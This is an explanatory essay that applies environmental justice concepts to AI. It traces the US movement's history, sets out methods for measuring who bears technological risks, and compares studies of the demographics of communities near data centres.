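# How AI harms and safety burdens fall on communities with little power

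## Environmental justice and the question it raises about AI

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm, someone bears it, and when a company or a government prevents the harm, someone bears the burden of preventing it. Who are those people, and did they have any say? Researchers and campaigners have asked the same questions about landfills and incinerators since the late 1970s. They study and campaign against the unequal sharing of environmental harm and of the power to prevent it, and their field is called environmental justice.

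### How the movement began in the United States

The first systematic figures came from Houston. In 1979 the lawyer Linda McKeever Bullard was fighting a garbage dump in a Black neighbourhood, in the first US lawsuit to challenge environmental racism under civil rights law. The sociologist Robert Bullard, then her husband, mapped the city's waste sites back to the 1920s for the case. He recalled the counts in Scientific American's *The Father of Environmental Justice Exposes the Geography of Inequity* (2023). All five city-owned landfills, three of the four private landfills and six of the eight city incinerators stood in predominantly Black neighbourhoods, while Black residents made up a quarter of the population. The plaintiffs still lost, because they could not prove that anyone had meant to discriminate.

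Environmental justice became a national issue in Warren County, North Carolina. In 1978 someone illegally dumped polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), a group of toxic industrial chemicals, along 241 miles of the state's roads, and the state needed somewhere to put the contaminated soil. According to *Siting of Hazardous Waste Landfills* (1983), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, officials reviewed more than 90 locations and ended with two that they considered essentially equivalent, one in Chatham County and one in Warren County. Chatham County refused to sell, and the state had no power to force a sale. The soil went to a Warren County township where 66 percent of residents were Black and 32 percent lived below the poverty line. The state held a public hearing there only after it had picked the site. In 1982 residents and the United Church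 of Christ's Commission for Racial Justice, a civil rights body, responded with a campaign of civil disobedience that led to more than 500 arrests.

Two members of Congress then asked GAO whether Warren County was typical. The auditors found four off-site hazardous waste landfills in eight southeastern states. Black residents made up 90, 66, 52 and 38 percent of the census areas that held them. The area with the lowest share, in South Carolina, was still above the state's 30 percent but below the surrounding county's 44 percent. This evidence is limited because there were only four sites, each in an area of fewer than 900 people. The auditors also said they had not examined, among other things, who lived in each place when the landfill arrived or whether the sites endangered the neighbours.

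Four years later, the United Church of Christ Commission for Racial Justice published national evidence in *Toxic Wastes and Race in the United States* (1987). Its researchers compared communities with and without commercial hazardous waste facilities. Minorities made up an average of 12 percent of the population in communities with no facility, 24 percent in those with one, and 38 percent in those with two or more, or with one of the country's five largest landfills. Race tracked the location of facilities more closely than any other variable they tested, including socio-economic status, even after they controlled for urbanisation and region. They also found that three in five Black and Hispanic Americans lived in communities with closed or abandoned toxic waste sites, but this figure alone overstates the disparity, because more than half of the whole US population did too.

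Later evidence was mixed. GAO's *Hazardous and Nonhazardous Waste* (1995) examined a nationwide sample of municipal landfills. At fewer than half of them, minority or low-income people made up a larger share of the population within a mile than in the rest of the county. GAO also summarised ten other studies, which reached conflicting results, covered different facilities, and used different methods and definitions of a minority. A pattern found for one hazard may not hold for another, and there is no reason to expect AI harms to be more consistent.

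The movement had meanwhile widened its demands beyond where dumps are located. In October 1991, about 1,100 people met in Washington at the First National People of Color Environmental Leadership Summit and adopted seventeen *Principles of Environmental Justice* (1991). The delegates demanded a right to take part "as equal partners at every level of decision-making", a right to safe work for people who would otherwise have to choose between danger and unemployment, full compensation for victims, and strict enforcement of informed consent.

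In 1994 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to identify and address disproportionate effects on minority and low-income populations. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025 (Environmental Law Institute, *What’s Left of Federal Environmental Justice?*, 2025). The Environmental Protection Agency then announced that it would terminate its environmental justice arm, and it took down EJScreen, the public tool that showed pollution data alongside demographic data. Civil rights law still forbids discrimination by anyone who receives federal money. Since a 2001 Supreme Court ruling, however, only the federal government can sue over unequal effects when nobody can show intent to discriminate. Residents in the position of the Houston plaintiffs now have fewer federal options than at any time in thirty years.

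### Three kinds of justice

The philosopher David Schlosberg sorted the grievances of US citizen movements into three categories. *Towards an Environmental Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (van Uffelen, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2025) applies these categories to AI.

Distributive justice is fairness in who gets benefits and who bears burdens. Anyone with an internet connection can ask a chatbot a question, but the water that cools the computers comes from one place. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026) compares nine data centre campuses and puts the water footprint of a single request at 0.098 millilitres at a campus in Nusajaya, Malaysia, and 1.155 millilitres at one in Horinger, northern China. Nearly all of that twelvefold gap comes from a weight for local scarcity, which runs from 1 to 11, so the two campuses use similar amounts of actual water per request. The weighting is a defensible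 choice because a litre matters more where water is scarce. People near Horinger bear that greater burden without getting a larger share of the answers.

Procedural justice is fairness in who is informed about a decision, who is heard and who can affect it. A company that wants to train a large model needs the agreement of its designers and investors and must obey the law. Van Uffelen and colleagues point out that the people who will live with the environmental effects usually have no part in the decision. The Warren County hearing shows why being informed is the weakest of the three. Residents learned about the landfill and spoke about it, but this didn't change where it went.

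Recognition is harder to define. It concerns whether others take a group's harms, knowledge and standing seriously. Suppose an image-labelling system has no label for people who are neither men nor women. The system treats them as if they did not exist, even though none of them has lost money or a vote. Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, use this case among others to argue that better accuracy will not solve the problem. Members of a group disagree about what an accurate portrayal of them would be, it is unclear who has the authority to decide, and an accurate portrayal can still keep people at a disadvantage. For example, if most engineers in a country are men, a model that always draws engineers as men is roughly accurate, but it does not help a girl who wants to become an engineer. Their test, taken from the political theorist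 Nancy Fraser, is whether the portrayal leaves people able to take part in society as equals.

The three often occur together. Officials are unlikely to consult a group they do not take seriously, and it is easier to place a burden on a group that nobody consults.

### What "little power" means

Power here means the practical ability to refuse a burden, move it elsewhere or make someone pay for it. A community can lack power because it has little money, few votes, weak legal status or a poor bargaining position, or because AI developers do not serve its language.

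A community can lack one kind of power while having another. The Houston neighbourhood in the 1979 lawsuit was suburban and middle class, but its residents' incomes did not keep the dump out. Chatham County escaped the PCB landfill because it owned the land and could refuse. Bargaining position matters even where people formally consent. The United Church of Christ Commission for Racial Justice observed that communities with high unemployment were especially vulnerable to anyone who presented a hazardous waste site as a source of jobs. A person who accepts distressing work on AI data because there is no other work is in a similar position. Language is the newest of these sources of disadvantage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, notes that current systems perform worse in languages that are less common in their training data,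 so a wealthy speaker of a small language can get a worse product than a poor speaker of English.

### The chain that produces an AI system

AI has no single source of harm comparable to a factory smokestack. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) catalogues how models, data, chips, money and staff move between organisations. One worry behind the project is that accountability is fragmented, because each of the many firms involved can blame another.

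The chain starts with chips and power. Chips need metals, and mining them leaves waste. Van Uffelen and colleagues describe a pit of toxic mud beside the Silver Peak mine in Nevada, and they estimate that about 35 percent of available tin goes into electronics of all kinds, not just those used for AI. The chips then go into data centres, large buildings full of computers that use electricity and often water for cooling. The burdens of data centres fall on their neighbours and on other customers of the same utilities.

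Developers collect text, images and sound from across the internet, including the work of people who never agreed to it. Companies then pay data workers to clean, sort, label, rate, moderate or test this material. People who use the products don't see much of this labour. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), a study made with a union of African data workers, traces 17 firms that operate in 43 of the continent's 55 countries, mostly for clients in North America and Europe. The workers first demand recognition of their skills and status, as a way to get better conditions.

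Training has two stages. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of chips run for weeks or months while the model learns patterns from the data, which again burdens the people living near the data centre. The resulting model can continue almost any text, including threats. Developers then refine it, in part with a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model produces several answers to the same request, people mark which they prefer, and training makes the model more likely to give answers of that kind. Developers often train a second model to predict the raters' choices and use it in their place, because no company could hire enough people to judge every answer. The finished model reflects the raters' tastes, languages and blind spots as well as their judgement.

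At deployment, the developer combines the model with other software and releases it to users. Developers often add a safety filter, a program that checks what the user types or what the model writes and blocks whatever it classes as harmful. A filter can let harmful material through or block harmless material. Its makers also need examples of what to block, which somebody has to read and label. Once the model is deployed, errors reach people, including job applicants, patients and benefit claimants who never chose to use AI.

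The last link is oversight, which includes monitoring by the developer, outside audits, regulators and courts. The burden here is mostly the lack of a remedy. A person who does not know that software made a decision, or who cannot complain in a language the company reads, is left with a lasting loss from an error that others could have had corrected.

### Harms of AI and safety burdens

People along this chain face both AI harms and safety burdens, which those who argue about AI often confuse. An AI harm comes from the system itself, as when a hiring model wrongly rejects an applicant. A safety burden comes from a measure meant to make AI safer. It can fall on a worker who reads descriptions of violence to help train a filter to catch them, or on a user whose innocent question the filter blocks.

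The difference matters because AI harms and safety burdens call for different remedies. A harm is a reason for more protection, while a safety burden is a reason to look at how companies provide that protection and who pays for it. Dropping the safety measure may bring back the original harm, quite possibly to the same people.

Environmental justice has dealt with this problem from the start, although the literature on AI seldom mentions it. The Warren County landfill was a safety measure. PCBs lay along 241 miles of road, where anyone might come into contact with them, and the state made the roadsides safer by moving the contaminated soil to a landfill in one township. The clean-up was worth doing, but residents objected to where the burden fell. The state had also considered trucking the soil to an existing landfill in Alabama, but that would not have been fairer, since the only off-site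 hazardous waste landfill that GAO found in Alabama was in an area that was 90 percent Black.

### Early proposals to apply environmental justice to AI

Researchers began applying environmental justice to AI in about 2021. That year, Emily Bender and colleagues wrote in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that the rising environmental damage from large language models "doubly punishes" marginalised communities, which are the least likely to benefit from the models and the most likely to suffer the damage. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, published a fuller case the same year, *From Tech to Justice*, in its "AI Lexicon" series. In it, Bergmann and Solomun argued that work on "sustainable AI" counted total energy and carbon and so overlooked the particular places and people harmed. They wanted those people to develop the impact assessments, and companies to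 sign binding agreements on benefits for the surrounding community.

Rakova and Dobbe (2023), in *Algorithms as Social-Ecological-Technological Systems*, applied the argument to algorithmic audits, the checks that outside or in-house reviewers run on automated systems. Auditors rely heavily on numerical definitions of fairness. In a survey of 189 people in or near the profession, respondents named lack of enforcement as one of their biggest problems. Rakova and Dobbe recommend using a wider range of evidence, giving people real access to redress, and evaluating systems where people use them.

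Later proposals differ on what a fair outcome would be. *Principles for Environmental Justice in Technology* (Paul, 2025) offers seventeen principles modelled on those of 1991. One requires that everyone share the burdens and benefits of technology equally; others call for open-source technology and a refusal to work with the police. Van Uffelen and colleagues would allow unequal shares on three conditions: the benefits outweigh the environmental impact, the worst-off gain as much as possible, and nobody falls below a minimum level of well-being. A medical chatbot that mainly helps poor patients in one country and uses water in a rich one fails Paul's test but could meet these conditions. The conditions are more usable than Paul's test, though van Uffelen and colleagues concede that nobody knows how to weigh a hobbyist's enjoyment of ChatGPT against a depleted river.

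These are all arguments about what people ought to do, and they offer little new evidence on who is worse off. Tools for finding out are only now appearing. *EJAI* (2026) presents a public map that shows US data centres alongside environmental and socio-economic indicators for each county, which covers some of what EJScreen did. The tool also lets users question simulated stakeholders, such as a corporate executive. This may help residents prepare for a meeting, but it does not replace asking them directly.

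### Harms without a location

The main objection to the analogy is that many AI harms are not tied to a place. Researchers can count the people who live near a landfill, but the people a lending model wrongly turns down are spread across a country and don't know one another. Even the physical burdens of AI are less fixed than those of a landfill, because operators can shift computing work between regions. *Towards Environmentally Equitable AI* (2024) treats this as an opportunity, since operators could make their scheduling software account for regional inequity, which it now ignores.

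Bergmann and Solomun offer a partial answer in "slow violence", the writer Rob Nixon's term for damage that is gradual, out of sight and dispersed across time and space. The term is a useful reminder that scattered harm is still harm, but it does not help anyone count that harm.

Researchers can still ask these questions about AI when the people harmed don't live in the same place. They can compare rates of harm between groups defined by language, job or legal status instead of postcode. They can also find out whether anyone consulted a group and whether its members can get compensation. Intent poses almost the same problem as before, since a model's errors can fall unevenly across groups without anyone planning it, and the people harmed may then have the same difficulty proving intent as the Houston plaintiffs did.

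The politics of environmental justice carries over least well to AI. Warren County's residents knew their neighbours and which road the trucks would take, and hundreds of people could stand on it. People whom an algorithm has wrongly refused often do not know that it happened to anyone else.

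## How to measure who bears a technological risk

For about twenty years, researchers disagreed about whether minority residents of the United States were more likely than others to live near hazardous waste. They used similar lists of facilities and the same national census, but much of the disagreement came from how they counted the neighbours. Anyone who measures who bears the risks of AI will face the same choices about how to count.

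An invented district with one polluting facility and three areas shows how much the method matters. Area A, just downwind of the facility, has 1,000 residents, 80 percent of them from minorities. Area B, which contains the facility, also has 1,000 residents, 20 percent of them from minorities. Area C, far from the facility, has 4,000 residents, also 20 percent from minorities. In total, the district has 1,800 minority residents and 4,200 others.

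### Comparing host areas with other areas

The simplest method is to compare the people in areas that contain a hazard with the people in areas that don't. The United Church of Christ's researchers did this in 1987 using ZIP codes. In the invented district, the host area is 20 percent minority and the rest is 32 percent minority (1,600 people out of 5,000). An analyst using this method would conclude that minority residents are less likely to live near the facility.

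This conclusion assumes that people inside the host area live closer to the hazard than people outside it. Mohai and Saha (2007), in *Racial Inequality in the Distribution of Hazardous Waste*, checked this for 608 commercial hazardous waste facilities across the United States. They found that 49 percent of the facilities stood within a quarter of a mile of the edge of their census tract, and 71 percent within half a mile. The tracts ranged from less than 0.1 square miles to more than 7,500. Host comparison therefore counts some people who live tens of miles from a facility as its neighbours, and counts people who live near it but just across a tract boundary as unaffected.

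### Counting everyone within a set distance

The obvious fix is to plot each facility's exact position, draw a circle around it and count the people inside. But the census publishes its figures for areas such as tracts, and the circle cuts through some of them. One rule counts everyone in an area if at least half of its land falls inside the circle. Another, areal apportionment, counts people in proportion to land. If the circle covers a quarter of a tract, it counts a quarter of the tract's residents. This method assumes that people are spread evenly across the tract, which is a poor assumption for a large rural tract with one town in it.

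In the hypothetical district, a one-mile circle includes areas A and B. Minorities make up 50 percent of the people inside the circle and 20 percent of those outside it, which reverses the earlier finding.

The real figures moved in the same direction. When Mohai and Saha compared host tracts with all other tracts, the host tracts were 25.4 percent nonwhite and the others 24.2 percent, a gap of only 1.2 percentage points. When they counted tracts lying mostly within a mile of the same 608 facilities, using the same 1990 census, the figures were 46.2 percent and 24.0 percent. Areal apportionment gave 43.2 percent and 24 percent.

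A good reason to trust the distance method is that its results stayed fairly stable when the geographic units changed. Under the half-the-land rule, the gap at one mile was 20.4 percentage points with block groups (units usually smaller than tracts), 22.2 with tracts and 25.5 with ZIP code areas. The gap varied even less under areal apportionment. The larger gap that the distance method finds is not in itself evidence that the method is better.

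### Modelling exposure

A circle takes no account of the wind. To model exposure, an analyst needs to know how much of each pollutant a facility releases, how toxic it is, when the releases happen, how tall the stack is, and which way and how fast the wind blows. A dispersion model turns these into an estimated concentration for each area. The mean exposure of a group is then:

Mean exposure = Σ (group's population in an area × concentration in that area) ÷ group's total population

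The sum includes all areas, even those with no pollution. Suppose the facility adds 3 units of pollution in area A, 1 in area B and none in area C. For minority residents, the sum is (800 × 3) + (200 × 1) + (800 × 0) = 2,600, which divided by 1,800 people gives 1.44 units each. For other residents, the sum is (200 × 3) + (800 × 1) + (3,200 × 0) = 1,400, which divided by 4,200 people gives 0.33 units each.

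The disparity ratio, one group's rate divided by the other's, puts all three methods on the same scale. A ratio above 1 means minority residents are worse off.

| Measure in the invented district | Minority residents | Other residents | Disparity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share living in the host area | 11.1% | 19.0% | 0.58 |
| Share living within a mile | 55.6% | 23.8% | 2.33 |
| Mean added pollution, in units | 1.44 | 0.33 | 4.33 |

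Exposure modelling is probably the best of the three methods for a pollutant with good emissions data, but such data are scarce. Mohai and Saha noted that few environmental justice studies had modelled dispersion, because complete records of what facilities release are hard to get, especially for hundreds of sites at once. They also defended distance as a useful measure in its own right, because people near a waste site may put up with noise, smells, traffic and lower house prices that an air model misses, even if no toxic chemical reaches them.

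Exposure alone does not measure the final burden, which also depends on a person's health and access to care. For example, someone with asthma and no doctor will suffer more from polluted air than a healthy neighbor who breathes the same air.

### Scoring cumulative impact

The methods so far deal with one hazard at a time, but a neighbourhood may have a freeway, a landfill and bad drinking water, as well as many residents who are already ill. Cumulative impact tools try to put all this into one number. California's CalEnviroScreen is the best known. According to the dataset description at Source Cooperative (2026), version 5.0 covers the state's 9,106 census tracts and uses 14 indicators of pollution and 9 of population characteristics, such as health and poverty. Each set produces a score from 0 to 10, and the tool multiplies the two:

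CalEnviroScreen score = pollution burden score × population characteristics score

Multiplying the two scores can rank a less polluted tract above a more polluted one. A tract that scores 8 for pollution and 4 for population characteristics gets 32, while a tract that scores 6 on both gets 36. This ranking is defensible if the same amount of pollution does more harm to people who are sick or poor, but the choice of formula is still a judgement, and a different one could rank the tracts differently.

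The ranking affects where California spends its climate money. CalEPA's *California releases CalEnviroScreen 5.0 to identify and prioritize pollution-burdened communities* (2026) credits the tool with helping to direct $9.2 billion of $12.8 billion in state climate investments to disadvantaged communities and other priority groups. State law reserves at least a quarter of the funds for communities that the agency designates as disadvantaged, and communities qualify mainly by scoring in the top 25 percent.

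Huynh, Chin and colleagues audited an earlier version of the tool. In *Potential for allocative harm in an environmental justice data tool* (2023), they found that 16 percent of tracts could change designation under different but reasonable modelling choices. In the published version, *Mitigating Allocative Tradeoffs and Harms in an Environmental Justice Data Tool* (2024), they estimated that designation raised a tract's funding by 104 percent, with a range of 62 to 145 percent. That came to about $2.08 billion over four years. They also warned that the model could be manipulated, since whoever adjusts the indicators can move money between neighbourhoods.

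A dispute of this kind broke out in summer 2026. CalMatters (2026) reported that six tracts in San Francisco's Chinatown and Tenderloin were in the top 25 percent in the draft of version 5.0 but not in the final version. Officials attributed the changes to newer data and small corrections. Local groups pointed out that nothing in the neighbourhoods had improved. Both can be right, because the score ranks tracts against each other and one can fall when others rise. Huynh told CalMatters that composite scores are meant for exploring data and that nobody should base decisions on them. He gave the example of indoor air quality, a problem in San Francisco that the tool leaves out because statewide data do not exist. The agency defended the single score as transparent and applicable everywhere.

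Huynh's objection is statistically sound but hard to act on, since the state has to divide the money by some rule. The sharp cut-off does more damage than the composite, because a trivial correction can take funding away from a neighbourhood near the line. The final rule softens the cut-off a little. Under CalEPA's *Disadvantaged Communities (DAC) Designation 2026* (2026), tribal lands also qualify, and so does a tract if it is in the top 5 percent for pollution alone or if at least a quarter of it overlaps with a tract designated in 2022.

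EJScreen, the federal tool, combined each of 13 environmental burdens with demographic data to give a separate index for each burden, as the Economic Policy Institute's *How Trump's erasure of environmental data is endangering communities of color* describes. Users could see that a place ranked high for both diesel fumes and lead paint, but they had to judge the combined burden themselves. Separate indexes avoid the arbitrary weights of a single score, but they give officials no simple way to rank places overall.

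### Choices that decide the result

Whichever method researchers use, they have to choose a unit of area, and the choice can change the result. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. *Visualizing Environmental Justice Issues in Urban Areas with a Community-based Approach* (2021) measured the length of heavy-traffic industrial roads within a mile of schools in Chicago. The burden was unequal across the city's large community areas, but the inequality was much more visible across census tracts, because larger units mix burdened streets with quiet ones.

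The comparison group matters as much. In the 1990s, one influential study found slightly fewer Black residents in tracts with waste facilities than in tracts without them. It compared host tracts only with others in metropolitan areas that already had a facility, whereas most other studies used the whole country. The narrower comparison shows who lives near a site within a city, while a national one also reflects the concentration of both industry and minority residents in cities. Both comparisons are valid, but their results can't be used interchangeably.

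The choice of comparison group also affects findings about income. *Communities Close to EPA-Regulated Data Centers Face Heightened Air Pollution* (Hampton and Nost, 2025) found no significant link between low income and air pollution around data centres when it ranked neighbourhoods nationally, but found one for two pollutants when it ranked them within each state. A campaigner quoted in the trade publication Waste Dive gave a likely reason for such differences: a family that is poor by San Francisco standards can look comfortable next to one in rural Mississippi.

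Statistical controls cause the most argument. Controlling for income means checking whether race still predicts where facilities stand among areas with similar incomes. Mohai and Saha controlled for income, education and occupation using both methods. With host comparison, the Black and Hispanic shares of a tract did not predict where facilities stood after these controls, and the results suggested that blue-collar areas simply had less political influence. With the one-mile method, both shares strongly predicted it even with the controls.

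Statistical controls help explain why a disparity exists, but they can mislead about whether it exists. If discrimination made some residents poorer, and poverty then led them to live beside a landfill, controlling for income removes part of the effect of discrimination from the estimate, even though the residents still live beside the landfill. The uncontrolled figure is therefore the right starting point for measuring who bears a burden.

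National averages can also hide local disparities. Hampton and Nost warn that their national figures may have "averaged" away particular places, since some low-income communities near data centres have dirty air even though no national pattern appears. A national finding, whether or not it shows a disparity, therefore does not establish whether a particular data centre burdens its neighbours unfairly.

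### Whether the hazard or the residents came first

A map of who lives near a facility today cannot show how they came to live there. The company may have chosen a minority neighbourhood, or it may have built in a mixed one where house prices then fell, better-off white residents left, and poorer people moved in because they could afford it. Fairer siting decisions would prevent the first case but do little about the second, which has more to do with housing.

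To tell them apart, researchers need census data from before and after each facility opened. Mohai and Saha (2015), in *Which came first, people or pollution?*, assembled this data for 319 hazardous waste facilities that opened between 1966 and 1995. They compared the population within three kilometres of each facility with the population beyond, using the census closest to the opening date and then the others from 1970 to 2000.

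The neighbourhoods were already disproportionately nonwhite around the time the facilities arrived. The gap then widened, but the changes had mostly begun ten or twenty years before the facility opened, so the facilities may not have caused them. White residents were already leaving and Hispanic and Asian residents were already moving in, while the number of Black residents changed little. Mohai and Saha conclude that neighbourhoods in transition attract facilities. They argue that companies take the path of least resistance, and that a place whose population is turning over has lost some of the leaders and organisations that would have fought back. When they repeated the analysis with host comparison, most of the disparities at the time of siting nearly disappeared, and some reversed.

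This is the strongest national evidence on the question, but it has gaps. The data start in 1970, so only the 238 facilities that opened after 1975 have census data from well before they opened. The results with controls are also less consistent than the main finding. After controlling for property values, education and occupation, a larger Black share of the population predicted a new facility only between 1976 and 1985, and a larger Hispanic share did in four of the six periods. No group's share predicted one between 1971 and 1975. Neither the Black nor the Hispanic share was a predictor in the early 1990s, although only 24 facilities opened in those years. The evidence that siting was unequal is therefore much stronger than the evidence that race, apart from class, explains it in every period.

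### What became of EJScreen

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took EJScreen offline on 5 February 2025, according to *EPA Removes EJScreen from Its Website* by the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative (EDGI), a group that tracks and preserves federal environmental data. By August, EDGI's co-founder had counted at least 16 federal tools on environment, health and equity that had disappeared since the change of president (WBUR, 2025). In April 2025, public interest groups sued over the removal of EJScreen. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2026 because the groups lacked standing, the legal right to bring it (Harvard EELP, *EPA Removed EJ Screen from Its Website*).

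The Public Environmental Data Partners, a coalition, hosts a copy that anyone can still use, along with other federal tools that the government has withdrawn. Social Explorer (2026), a commercial data service, offers its subscribers an updated version. Outside developers also maintain a separate version of EJAM, the companion program that runs the same analysis for hundreds or thousands of sites at once. Hampton and Nost used an archived copy of EJAM to analyse their 550 data centres. Former EPA staff have formed a group to build successors, and several states have their own tools. Michigan released a new version of its tool in March 2026 (Michigan EGLE, *State releases new-look version of MiEJScreen online resource*, 2026).

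The method has therefore survived, but copies go out of date. In November 2025 EJScreen's population figures still came from surveys taken between 2018 and 2022, although an update would normally have come out that summer. A copy also lacks official standing. Some companies had used the federal tool to report who lived near their sites. Waste Dive found that one of them, the waste company Republic Services, dropped these figures from its 2024 sustainability report.

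People can also put too much trust in official-looking numbers. In the user study for *EJAI*, the 2026 data-centre map, some of the 15 participants checked the AI's claims but treated the map's metrics as official. In an earlier trial, a participant who could not find a figure for freshwater withdrawals used a different water indicator, unsure whether that was right. Facts about a particular site, such as how much water a data centre uses, are often missing, and no mapping method can make up for that.

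### Measuring harms that have no place on a map

Most of this also applies to harms that are not tied to a location, with groups of people taking the place of areas. Suppose a government agency uses software that suspends benefit payments it classes as suspicious. A researcher first has to define the hazard specifically, as the wrongful suspension of a payment rather than "the algorithm". Catalogues of harms help at this step. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Katell et al., 2024) reviews 167 papers and sorts the risks they identify into 14 categories that affect individuals, society or the living environment. The catalogue is useful as a checklist, but it does not measure how often each harm occurs. Many of the papers dealt with bias, which may only mean that bias is easier to study than harms such as dependence on a single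 supplier.

Next comes the exposed population, which is everyone whose claim the software screens. Then the researcher needs the error rate in each group, the average loss from an error, and the share of that loss that people never recover through appeals or compensation. Multiplying these gives a rough equivalent of mean exposure:

Mean burden = share of group exposed × error rate × average loss × share of loss not recovered

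Invented numbers again show why every term matters. Say that 40 percent of a minority-language group claim benefits, against 20 percent of everyone else. The software wrongly suspends 5 percent of claimants in both groups, and each suspension costs $600. Officials answer complaints only in the main language, so the minority group recovers 20 percent of its losses and the others recover 80 percent. The mean burden is 0.40 × 0.05 × $600 × 0.80 = $9.60 per member of the minority group, and 0.20 × 0.05 × $600 × 0.20 = $1.20 for everyone else. The disparity ratio is 8, although the software is equally accurate for both groups. An auditor who compared only error rates would have passed it. (Error rates often differ as well, and the arithmetic behind that comes later.)

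The last step is to ask who benefits. If the software saves public money, all taxpayers gain a little while a small group of claimants is harmed by its mistakes. The formula leaves out this imbalance, as well as losses that have no sensible price, such as a missed rent payment that ends in eviction.

Measuring AI harms involves the same choices in new forms. A researcher who compares claimants with the whole population gets a different answer from one who compares claimants with each other. Broad categories such as "non-native speakers" can hide very bad outcomes for one language group. Researchers must also ask whether the technology or the disadvantage came first, because an agency may try out new software on people who were already poor and under suspicion. To separate the software's effect from those earlier conditions, a researcher needs records from before the agency started using it.

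Access to data is the hardest part, because only the agency knows whose claims the software screened.

### Environmental-justice audits of algorithms

Rakova and Dobbe offer an audit for systems where such numbers are missing or inconclusive. The audit consists of open questions about how a system affects people's relations with nature, what its hardware takes from the environment, and how it changes social life. Some questions concern material needs, such as whether collecting and labelling data interferes with people's access to water, food or energy. Others concern knowledge and power: which data the auditors treat as evidence, who can see the results, and whether the affected community can change the audit's design.

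Rakova and Dobbe draw some of their proposals for acting on the answers from environmental disputes. In Britain, researchers brought specialists and citizens together to compare options for disposing of radioactive waste, using both numerical scoring and discussion. Rakova and Dobbe favour this kind of open appraisal over a narrow cost-benefit analysis that ends in one recommendation. They also want official channels through which users can report and contest harm. At present, such reports are used mostly by independent researchers, who audit a company without any contractual obligation to it. On the question of who benefits, they cite a data licence written by a Māori community in New Zealand, which requires any benefit from the community's data to return to its source.

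The main advantage over a standard fairness audit is that people outside the company help decide what counts as harm. In the benefits example, claimants would probably have mentioned the complaints office long before an auditor thought to measure it. Rakova and Dobbe also cite warnings about "participation washing", in which a company consults people to make a decision look legitimate. Their framework has no scoring rule or threshold at which a system fails, so a company could answer every question at length and change nothing. They leave its use in practice to future work.

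## Who lives near data centres

Data centres have fixed locations, so researchers can count the people who live near them, as they do for landfills. Several groups did this for the United States in 2025 and 2026, and their headline results contradict each other.

Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber (2026), in *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion*, matched 5,105 built and planned data centre campuses to their census tracts and concluded that data centres do not systematically locate in poorer or less white tracts. Six months later, the Multiracial Democracy Project's *Redlining in the Age of AI* (2026), written at George Washington University and American University, analysed 5,291 centres and 81,000 tracts and found racial disparities. Majority-Black tracts had 2.2 times the odds of hosting a centre compared with white tracts in the same state, as Gault (2026)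 reports in *Black Neighborhoods Are Twice as Likely To House a Data Center*. The figure was 2.6 for majority-Hispanic tracts and 4.2 for majority-Asian ones. Mahoney (2026), in *Data Centers Flood Black Communities Without Residents Having a Say*, described majority-Black communities as more than twice as likely to host a centre. This paraphrase is fair because few tracts host any centre, and odds are close to probabilities when something is rare.

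Hampton and Nost studied only 550 EPA-regulated centres, just under a tenth of the national total. About 4 million people live within a mile of them, roughly 7,300 per site. People of colour are overrepresented in these neighbourhoods, but poor people usually are not. In Washington State, the nonprofit Front and Centered compiled its own list of 81 centres, since no official list exists, and overlaid it on the state's environmental health map. More than half the centres are in the tracts with the highest shares of people of colour, according to Inside Climate News' *More Than Half of Washington State's Data Centers*. *Urban infrastructure and fossil fuel industrial legacy drive US data center siting* (Ancona, Lauber Bonomo, Rozhkov and colleagues, 2026) maps 4,283 centres and models what attracts them. The models leave out race, but one includes poverty.

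| Study | Data centres | Comparison | Race | Income or poverty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues | 5,105 campuses, built and planned | Host tracts with all other US tracts | Hosts less white up to 2023, slightly whiter for planned sites | Hosts have higher incomes |
| Multiracial Democracy Project | 5,291 | Tracts within the same state | Higher odds in majority-Black, Hispanic and Asian tracts | Used as a control |
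| Hampton and Nost | 550 regulated by the EPA | Areas within a mile with the national median | More people of colour | Usually not poorer |
| Front and Centered | 81 in Washington State | Host tracts on a state health map | Over half in tracts with the highest shares of people of colour | Part of a combined health score |
| Ancona and colleagues | 4,283 | 2,137 counties | Not in the model | Slightly fewer centres in poorer counties |

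The Washington figures are the weakest evidence here. The state's health map sorts tracts into ten equal groups, so about 40 percent of all tracts score 7 or above. Nearly half of the 81 data centres are in such tracts, but with so few centres, a gap that small could be chance. The finding on race may be stronger, depending on which tracts count as having the "highest" shares. The disparity would be very large if half the centres were in the top tenth of tracts, but slight if half were in the top 40 percent.

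### Built centres and planned ones

The two largest studies disagree much less about centres that already exist. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues grouped the campuses in their study by opening date. In each cell below, the first figure is for tracts that received a centre in that period and the second is for all other tracts.

| Opening date | Non-Hispanic white | Median income | In poverty | People per sq km | Rural population |
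|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2023 | 50% / 58% | $95,216 / $85,646 | 14% / 14% | 1,534 / 2,080 | 8% / 23% |
| 2024–2025 | 55% / 58% | $112,908 / $85,681 | 9% / 14% | 610 / 2,078 | 22% / 23% |
| 2026–2030 (planned) | 60% / 58% | $91,608 / $85,678 | 11% / 14% | 383 / 2,089 | 41% / 22% |

(The "other" tracts include some that host centres from a different period, but these number in the hundreds against about 84,000, so they barely move the averages.)

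Tracts that received a data centre between 2010 and 2023 were eight percentage points less white than the rest. That gap is far too large to be chance, and the Multiracial Democracy Project found a gap in the same direction. Tracts that received one in 2024 or 2025 were three points less white, but this could be chance because there were only about 140 of them. Tracts with planned sites are two points whiter than the rest.

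The claim that there is no systematic pattern therefore rests largely on data centres that have not been built yet. Companies have announced about 3,900 openings for 2026 to 2030, an average of 65 a month, and these make up most of the dataset. On average, host tracts are less white than other tracts for centres opening up to 2027, and whiter only for those due to open from 2028 to 2030.

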